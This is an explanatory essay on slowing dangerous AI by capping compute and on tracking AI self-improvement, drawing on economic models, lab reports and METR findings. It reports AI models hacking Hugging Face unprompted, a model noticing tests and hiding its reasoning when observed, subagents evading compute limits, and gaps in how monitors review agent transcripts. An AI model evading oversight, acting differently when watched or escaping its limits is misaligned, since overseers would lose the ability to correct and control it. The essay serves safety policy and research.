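# Slowing a misaligned or rival AI by limiting its compute and tracking its self-improvement

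## What does it mean to slow an AI by limiting its compute?

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Engineers measure it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours, one chip working for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. A developer can copy software in moments, but somebody has to buy, house and power every chip. Several proposals for surviving dangerous AI rely on this difference. They would keep the AI, or the project building it, short of compute rather than try to make the AI safe.

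An AI company uses compute in three main ways. Training is the long computation that produces a model, the program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test ideas for better algorithms or data before committing to a full training run. Running a finished model, called inference, uses compute every time someone asks it a question. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example of how a company might divide its compute. Research that makes AI more capable, including training and experiments, takes 64 percent. Serving customers takes 19 percent, screening for misuse 4 percent, and other research, such as safety work, another 4 percent, while 7 percent sits idle.

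The boundaries between uses of compute are blurry. Running a finished model is part of research when the model writes code for the company's own researchers. A company can also train its next model on conversations with customers. Larsen and Dean count both as capability research. Chips moved out of research would probably still be used, because demand for the output of finished models appears to be growing much faster than the supply, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

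### Misalignment and self-improvement

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because training shapes a model's behaviour, and the result can differ from what the developers had in mind. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. Whether or not those models had any lasting goal of their own, they did something nobody had asked for. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that part of the background emerged only afterwards. OpenAI had been training models for months without noticing that they had access to what amounted to a shared message board.

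Self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They already do some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, although people still chose the goals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Self-improvement becomes recursive when each generation speeds up the next, and its end point would be a system that designs and builds its own successor without people. If that made capability grow faster and faster, researchers would call it an intelligence explosion.

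The two problems make each other worse. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. It also expects that the pace of progress in a fully automated laboratory would depend on available compute and the discovery of more efficient methods, rather than on human labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion, though how much limited compute would slow progress is disputed.

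### Why limit the chips and not the goals

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two families. Motivation selection tries to give the AI goals that suit human interests, while capability control tries to limit what the AI can do, whatever its goals are. Keeping an AI short of hardware is a form of capability control that Bostrom calls stunting. John Danaher summarises the two families in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

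Limiting an AI's compute doesn't require knowing its goals, because a program can't run without chips, whether it is obedient or deceitful. By contrast, we can rely on motivation selection only as far as we can check that it has worked, and the current checks are poor. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's model Astra. Safety testers found that around half the time Astra could tell it was in a test, so its good behaviour there proved little. The other main check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

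Notes to *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, point out that stunting and similar methods seem only to stall a superintelligence. That is true, and delay is more or less the purpose for those who want to slow AI down. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the premise that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if restraint gives alignment research more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on research compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They add that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

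### Three targets and the levers for each

Proposals to limit compute have three different targets, and the practical difference between them is who controls the chips.

A rival's project runs on chips that belong to a competing state or company. Outsiders who want to slow it cannot turn those chips down, so they can only refuse to supply more, get further ahead, or do damage. This can seem worthwhile even if the rival's AI isn't misaligned, since an AI that faithfully serves a hostile government is frightening too. A company has nearly complete technical control over its own AI and can reassign its chips or switch them off the same day. But it may be unwilling to do so because, as 80,000 Hours points out, every week of holding back gives rivals a chance to win over its customers, investors and researchers.

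An escaped AI runs on computers its developers do not control, perhaps without the owners' knowledge, so no single party can cut it off. One commenter in *Superintelligence 13* thought that people could still stop a runaway AI by switching off all computers and networks in a worldwide blackout lasting days, and estimated that this would cause millions of deaths and a financial depression of several years.

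A state can race its rival by building up its own compute while using export controls to keep advanced chips from the other side. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to maintain export controls even while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. A state can also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres, or threaten to. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a negotiated version of that threat, in which each side would hold kill switches over compute the other had added since the deal, for use if the deal broke down.

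A company can slow its own AI with a research cap, which limits the share of chips that may go to making AI more capable. To slow an escaped AI, the owners of the computers it uses would have to find it and disconnect it.

All of these measures go together with tracking self-improvement, because somebody has to decide when to use them. A cap that comes years too early sacrifices a lot for little benefit, and one that comes after self-improvement has finished is useless. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research in advance. If a company crossed one, policy would push it to move resources from the risky research to other work, such as new applications of existing AI.

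### Starving an AI and forbidding a stronger one

Limiting an AI's compute slows the development of more powerful AI, while a ban on building more powerful AI forbids it. The two rules are easy to confuse, partly because both may be written as a number of chips or operations. When Larsen and Dean reallocate their example compute budget, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Research continues with about 30 percent of the compute it had before, and the company still develops stronger models, but later.

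A prohibition sets a limit that developers may not build past, however long they are willing to take. In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard cap on the computation used for any one neural network, together with a rate limit, and argues that this could probably prevent runaway superintelligence. Existing models could keep running as before, which 80,000 Hours emphasizes because many people hear "slow down AI" and imagine someone unplugging ChatGPT. A ban on building therefore does nothing about a dangerous model that is already running, while cutting that model's compute would slow it.

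Politicians and companies are now arguing over whether to slow AI development or stop it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers a stop infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a speed limit in the form of a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successors. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14, as The Straits Times reported. Representative Greg Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned outright, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

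Cutting research compute to zero amounts to prohibiting the research for as long as the cut lasts. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference.

### The early form of the idea, and the first replies

The proposal predates all of these systems. Around 2015, contributors to the forum LessWrong were discussing how to get useful work out of a superintelligent AI without letting it remake the world. Stuart Armstrong suggested "reduced impact", which means giving the AI a strong motive to leave the world looking as though it had never been switched on. In *The AI, the best human advisor*, the AI shares a sealed box with a computer emulation of a human brain, and one of them sends out investment advice. To avoid revealing itself as the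 sender, the AI would have to choose advice that the emulated human could conceivably have sent.

A commenter found this needlessly elaborate and asked, "Why not just limit" the AI's "computational resources or level of self improvement?" The answer was that a level of self-improvement is very hard to define, and that nobody knows how limited resources translate into limited abilities.

Larsen and Dean need to separate capability research from everything else a company does, but they admit that they have no crisp definition of it and would rely on a mix of AI classifiers and human judgement. The link between hardware and ability is no clearer. Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy, in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), suggest restricting an AI's memory, clock speed or electricity to keep it at or below the level of an average person. But they concede that an AI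 on limited hardware could think at human speed and still think far better than any human. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* reports that its author and two other writers on AI risk each estimated that a current high-end personal computer could probably run an AI with general human-level ability. Nobody has tested these estimates, but if they are roughly right, a limit that applies only to large data centres would not stop someone from running such an AI on a personal computer.

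The commenter next suggested adding a penalty for using compute to the AI's utility function, the score it tries to maximise. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a post from about the same time, gives an example in which someone asks an AI for a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. An AI that maximises its chance of success might use every available processor, rewrite its own code and produce a plan that is 99.99 percent certain to work but involves taking over the world. If the designer instead asks it to find any plan with a 90 percent chance of success as quickly as possible, the AI has a reason to stay no more intelligent than the task requires.

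This is ingenious, but it loses the main advantage of limiting compute, which is that a physical shortage of chips constrains an AI whatever its goals. A penalty in the utility function works only if the AI's goals came out as the designer intended. One commenter under the post asked why the fastest plan should be the safest. Another doubted that a company able to build a very powerful AI would settle for a weaker one, and 80,000 Hours says something similar about companies today.

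Commenters on both posts raised the "subagent problem", in which an AI under a limit builds a second AI, or copies itself into one, that has no such limit. The *Genie* post concedes that its AI might hand over a slightly altered version of its own source code as the answer. The commenter who had started the argument replied that the AI sits in a box, so its owners can measure all the computing inside, including any by subagents. This seems right if the measurement covers every machine, and it is roughly what auditors of a company's compute would attempt now. Larsen and Dean worry about a human version of the same evasion, in which a developer obeys a restriction on some of its chips and hides the rest. A later post, *Slowed ASI*, suggests running AI on chemical or DNA-based computers too slow to be dangerous. A commenter there observed that the AI could eventually write a version of itself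 for ordinary hardware, though he thought having to do so would still be a large obstacle to a takeover.

An AI much cleverer than the people overseeing it might still get around the limit, by deceiving whoever monitors its compute or by escaping. According to Danaher's summary, Bostrom thinks any control has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to impose one afterwards. The commenter on Armstrong's post accepted something similar about his own proposal, saying that if the AI can leave the box, "we've already failed". The reply was that reduced impact could control even an AI that was able to leave.

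## How much compute does an AI need to improve itself?

The LessWrong commenter who wanted to limit an AI's computing resources was told that nobody knows how limited resources translate into limited abilities. Economists have since made some progress on this question for one ability, AI research. They treat it like any other kind of production, with research labour and compute for experiments as the inputs. The output is software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability out of the same chips.

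Once AI systems do the research, a developer needs compute both to run experiments, as it always has, and to run the AI researchers. The number of AI researchers can grow even if the stock of chips doesn't, because an algorithm that halves the computation a model needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies. So a developer could end up with a thousand times as many researchers but no more compute for their experiments. Economists disagree about whether its research would then go much faster.

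### Labour and compute as ingredients

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the resulting effective research effort, K is research compute, and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The key parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes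 K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the Cobb–Douglas function.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit of each input, so that F is 1. AI then multiplies its research labour by a thousand while its compute stays the same. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1000)², or about 266. The extra researchers have made up for the lack of extra chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments and discarding bad ideas before testing them. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1000), which is just under 2. A million times the labour would still give just under 2, because most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

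The same arithmetic shows what happens when somebody takes chips away from the enlarged company.

| Inputs | F if σ = 2 | F if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of compute, 1 of labour | 1 | 1 |
| 1 unit of compute, 1,000 of labour | 266 | 2 |
| 0.1 units of compute, 1,000 of labour | 255 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 units of compute, 100 of labour | 27 | 0.2 |

Losing nine tenths of its experiment compute cuts the company's research effort by 4 percent if σ is 2, and by 90 percent if σ is 0.5. In the bottom row, the company also loses nine tenths of the chips that run its AI researchers, and effort falls to a tenth whatever σ is. A cap on experiments alone might therefore achieve very little, while a cap that also covers AI labour would reduce research effort at either value of σ. Larsen and Dean propose a cap on both.

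To get from research effort to the pace of progress, Whitfill and Wu use a second equation:

improvement in A per unit of time = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since a hundred teams working in parallel rarely make a hundred times the progress of one. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last, and if φ is above 1, it is easier.

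Whitfill and Wu then ask when A would grow explosively on a fixed stock of chips, assuming an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. Earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues found mixed evidence across fields on whether it does. If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, which is harder to satisfy the more compute matters. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, so φ alone must exceed 1. A constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

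If σ is below 1, the existing shortage of chips may prevent a software-only explosion without anyone cutting compute. If σ is above 1 and φ + λ exceeds 1, cutting compute slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

The assumption that an AI can fully replace a human researcher also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before full replacement, when some research tasks still need people. It treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of human labour for those tasks holds back research as a whole. By design, the model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute, which could slow research further.

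### One set of data and two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies responded as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. A company that responds by buying much more compute per researcher is treating the two as substitutes. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the database PitchBook, and training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise estimated them from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor.

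With raw compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is estimated at 2.58. If that is right, each can easily replace the other, and a shortage of chips would do little to slow a large workforce of AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They did this because a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one, so as models grow, researchers need bigger experiments to learn anything useful. They calculate the number of experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor x for how well results carry over from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is good enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In economic theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically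 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers contributes nothing unless the number of experiments rises with them.

The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a single experiment near the size of the largest training runs. A unit of compute became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when a substitute gets cheaper. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near that size became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies spent a growing share on those experiments too, as buyers do when the price rises on something they can't easily do without.

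I would not put much weight on either number, and neither, it seems, do Whitfill and Wu.

They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrary Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade. The version based on near-frontier experiments is especially sensitive to such a change, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of these experiments never changed.

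The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, which would make compute and labor complements rather than substitutes. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, which seems to understate the change. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stayed close to zero under the same method.

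If algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments, the effect of a cap is harder to assess. A company under a cap might shrink its next big training run by the same factor as its experiments, which would keep the ratio between them the same. By this formula, the company could keep improving its algorithms about as fast as before, though the smaller training run would still produce a weaker model. If the company instead kept its models at their current size, it could run fewer useful experiments, and the cap would have its full effect on algorithmic progress.

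The answer also depends heavily on x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which assumes that AIs are no better than human researchers at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. If AIs are better at this, they need less compute for each useful result.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

There is some direct evidence on how misleading small experiments can be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They removed modern components one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

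Most of the changes tested made training less than twice as efficient on their own. Together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, they made it 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total gain at small scale stayed below a hundredfold.

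Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by training Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at a typical 2023 training budget of about 10^22 operations. A better way of dividing compute between model size and data added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct. The total reconstructed progress is 3,360-fold, which is still short of the original estimate by a factor of about 6.5.

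A developer with fewer chips gets less out of the algorithms it already has, because part of their advantage appears only in large training runs. It may also overlook good new algorithms. A researcher limited to small runs would have seen that the Transformer was a useful improvement, but might not have guessed how large its advantage would become. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits to compute scaling, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

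The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, though (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the 352-fold figure comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond that size. The results are also sensitive to how well the LSTM scales, and few people have worked on tuning large LSTMs. The study stops at 2023, before developers put so much work into reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering.

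Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, and use a deliberately extreme example to show what this could mean. A is again the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage of chips. In the example, capability instead equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With both at 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 adds nothing. Cutting T tenfold, to 10, reduces capability a hundredfold, to 100.

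But they also offer an explanation that would make caps less effective. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers were buying more chips every year, which left no reason to look for other kinds. A company facing a lasting shortage would have a reason to look, and academic laboratories already do so to some extent. If this is right, a cap would slow progress most in its early years and less as researchers adapted, but nobody has tested this on a well-funded AI company.

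### Whether self-improvement can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, also estimated how close AI development is to what they call self-sustaining acceleration. In this scenario, progress in AI capability keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability going to infinity in finite time.

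Their condition uses elasticities, which state by what percentage one thing changes when another changes by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if three of these multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

One estimate of the return to research divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It puts both at about a tripling each year, so the return is about 1. The same estimate puts the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Hardly anyone has measured the third quantity, how research effort responds to capability. For the product of all three to reach 1, it would have to be 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the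 index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. They conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough.

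The reported gain of 9 percent is below the 15 percent threshold, but a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse that result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year once every part of training is included. Using that figure instead of a tripling lowers the threshold to about 7 percent. However, they also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is therefore growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

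In a separate estimate, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the return to research between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives a probability of about 60 percent that software progress would accelerate after AI had taken over the research completely. The range is so wide that the data are compatible with progress either slowing or accelerating.

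Even if the condition held today, it might not hold for long. AI tends to help more with some parts of the work than others, and the parts it helps least then limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes whose compute requirements add up. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one but doesn't change the other, the total can't fall below what the other needs. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such effects to produce "growth spurts" that die down again.

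The best evidence they give for acceleration is that AI already contributes to the research, as the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI indicate. They also cite forecasts from August 2025, in which experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 percent.

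They cite several reasons to doubt acceleration: the two compute bottlenecks, the possibility that progress depends more on data than on algorithms, and an experiment by METR on diminishing returns. METR let AI agents spend money on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents' results come from a single run, but they fit the idea that adding more AI labour of current quality soon stops helping.

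The feedback described so far runs through software. AI companies also benefit from a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue and investment, which the companies spend on more chips. This loop could relieve a compute bottleneck without any new algorithm. Limiting the supply of chips would break it directly. Local opposition to data centres is already having a small effect of this kind in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

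### Ten times the compute, five times the speed

The theory is unsettled, but the AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026). Forethought quotes the figure in a warning about compute overhang, the stock of chips that could build up during a pause. A hundred times the compute would make the explosion 25 times faster, so a year-long explosion would take about two weeks. With ten thousand times the compute, it would take less than a day.

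The estimate fits a rule in which speed is proportional to compute to the power 0.7, since 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5.

The same rule also gives the effect of a cut in compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company keeps about 30 percent of its research compute. Raising 0.3 to the power 0.7 gives 0.43, so research runs at 43 percent of its former speed. An intelligence explosion that would have taken one year then takes about 2.3 years, a delay of about 16 months. It would take about 1.6 years if the compute were halved and five years if it were cut to a tenth. A government would have to remove 63 percent of the compute to double the length of the explosion.

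These delays apply only to the explosion itself. They don't include any time a cap adds by slowing ordinary progress beforehand, and they hold only if the cap stays in force throughout.

Whitfill and Wu's equations can produce the same rule. If a cap cuts the compute for experiments and the compute for AI researchers by the same factor, and AI does nearly all the research, progress slows by that factor raised to the power λ. With λ at 0.7, a tenfold cut slows research fivefold, whatever the value of σ. This makes the rule plausible but doesn't confirm it, because λ is uncertain.

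The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it based only some of the parameters in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) on data and the rest on intuition. One of the project's forecasters wrote that he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when powerful AI would arrive. A disclaimer added to the project's earlier attempt, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, also mentions substantial reliance on intuitive judgement. The figure of five also describes the effect of increasing compute, so applying it to cuts assumes that the relationship is the same in both directions.

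The rule may be good enough for small cuts in compute, but it could fail for large ones because it always predicts an explosion, however few chips remain. It predicts that with 1 percent of the compute, a one-year explosion would take 25 years. But in the project's own simulations, the outcomes range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls and needs more compute to reach superintelligence. The simulated companies run short of compute for experiments once AI has automated their coding, and further gains in coding then help less and less. In the fastest runs, progress continues because of improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to do and learning from them. If taste doesn't improve quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, a severe cut could prevent the explosion for as long as the cut lasted, and the rule would badly underestimate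 the delay. The dependence of algorithms on scale also suggests that the rule could underestimate the delay from a severe cut.

The rule could also overestimate the delay. A company with a huge AI workforce and few chips could shift to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. A deep cut in compute that lasted for years would give it the strongest reason to do so and the most time to learn how. The project's model leaves this possibility out, but one of the forecasters adjusted by hand for it and for the automation of chip production and the wider economy. He put the probability that superintelligence would follow within three years of fully automated coding at 60 percent, compared with the model's 43 percent.

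## Can anyone tell in time that an AI is improving itself?

Anyone who plans to cut an AI's compute once it starts improving itself has to notice when that happens. They could track how capable new models are, how much of the research AI does, or how fast the research is going. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying the speed of research, with access to much more evidence than outsiders have. It estimated that progress there had nearly doubled in speed, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

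### What benchmark trends miss

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50 percent success rate, a large jump to what was then a record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that at an 80 percent success rate the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

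METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Models with horizons of 16 and 60 hours might get similar scores on the existing tasks. The measure is therefore least precise for the strongest models, which are the most likely to be useful in research.

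The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A government monitoring this index would have seen the rate of progress nearly double. But the change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason before answering and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. People developed those methods, which seem a more likely cause of the speedup than AI doing its own research. A benchmark trend can show that progress has sped up, but identifying the cause requires further investigation.

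It also takes time to be sure that a trend has changed. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a margin of error that reaches down to 151.5. If progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, new models would gain 1.25 points a month on the old trend, so after two months their lead would be only about the size of that margin. One high score might be a fluke, and companies release their best models months apart, so an outside observer could easily need half a year to be confident.

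Outsiders also can't test models that companies haven't released. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR published its findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that these internal models make it untenable to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who knew only about the public models, he writes, could still argue this.

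### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic tries to measure self-improvement more directly with its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

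To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Using an AI judge makes it practical to rate so many tasks. But the index is meant to warn people about AI they may not be able to trust, and a misaligned model could avoid attention by giving low ratings. Nothing suggests that Claude did this. A simple check would be to have people rate a sample of the tasks.

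The figure of 26 percent is also easy to mistake for a measure of speed. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, and that AI does some share of them instantly while the rest take as long as before. Then

speed of research = 1 / (1 − share of the work that AI does)

With a share of 26 percent, research goes 1.35 times as fast. If METR is right that progress has doubled, much of the gain probably comes from work in which Claude only assists. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people rather than by working alone.

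The same formula gives a speed of 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90 percent and 100 when it does 99 percent. Real research wouldn't follow this exactly, because tasks overlap and a shortage of compute for experiments could slow all of the work. But if the formula is even roughly right, most of the acceleration comes near the end, as the last human work is automated. A government that waited for the index to reach 90 percent would have little time left. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. That is a lot to infer from an index that was below 1 percent in February 2026, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

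OpenAI has announced a milestone, whereas Anthropic publishes a percentage. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people setting the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that an OpenAI post on automating research that month also mentioned a pause in some training after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. A company can use a milestone like this to announce that a system can do a kind of work, but the milestone doesn't show how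 much of the company's research the system does or how much faster the research goes.

The two companies' figures can't be compared, because Anthropic's index covers a share of tasks and OpenAI's milestone concerns the difficulty of the tasks that one system can do. Either company could be further along. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking several metrics together because no single one follows automation closely. It suggests including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research budget between capital and labour. Both could reveal a shift even if the company's AI models gave misleading answers, since payroll and purchasing records don't depend on what the models output.

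Anthropic also monitors what its AI agents do, which matters if an AI starts research that nobody asked for. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at a time in August. An automated system checks their actions beforehand, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system reviews the work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see around 50, or one in 2,000. Whether people would notice unauthorised research therefore depends mostly on how well the automated systems rank the other transcripts.

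### Whether the research has sped up

METR tried to measure acceleration itself. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. METR found that recent progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times as fast as progress before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

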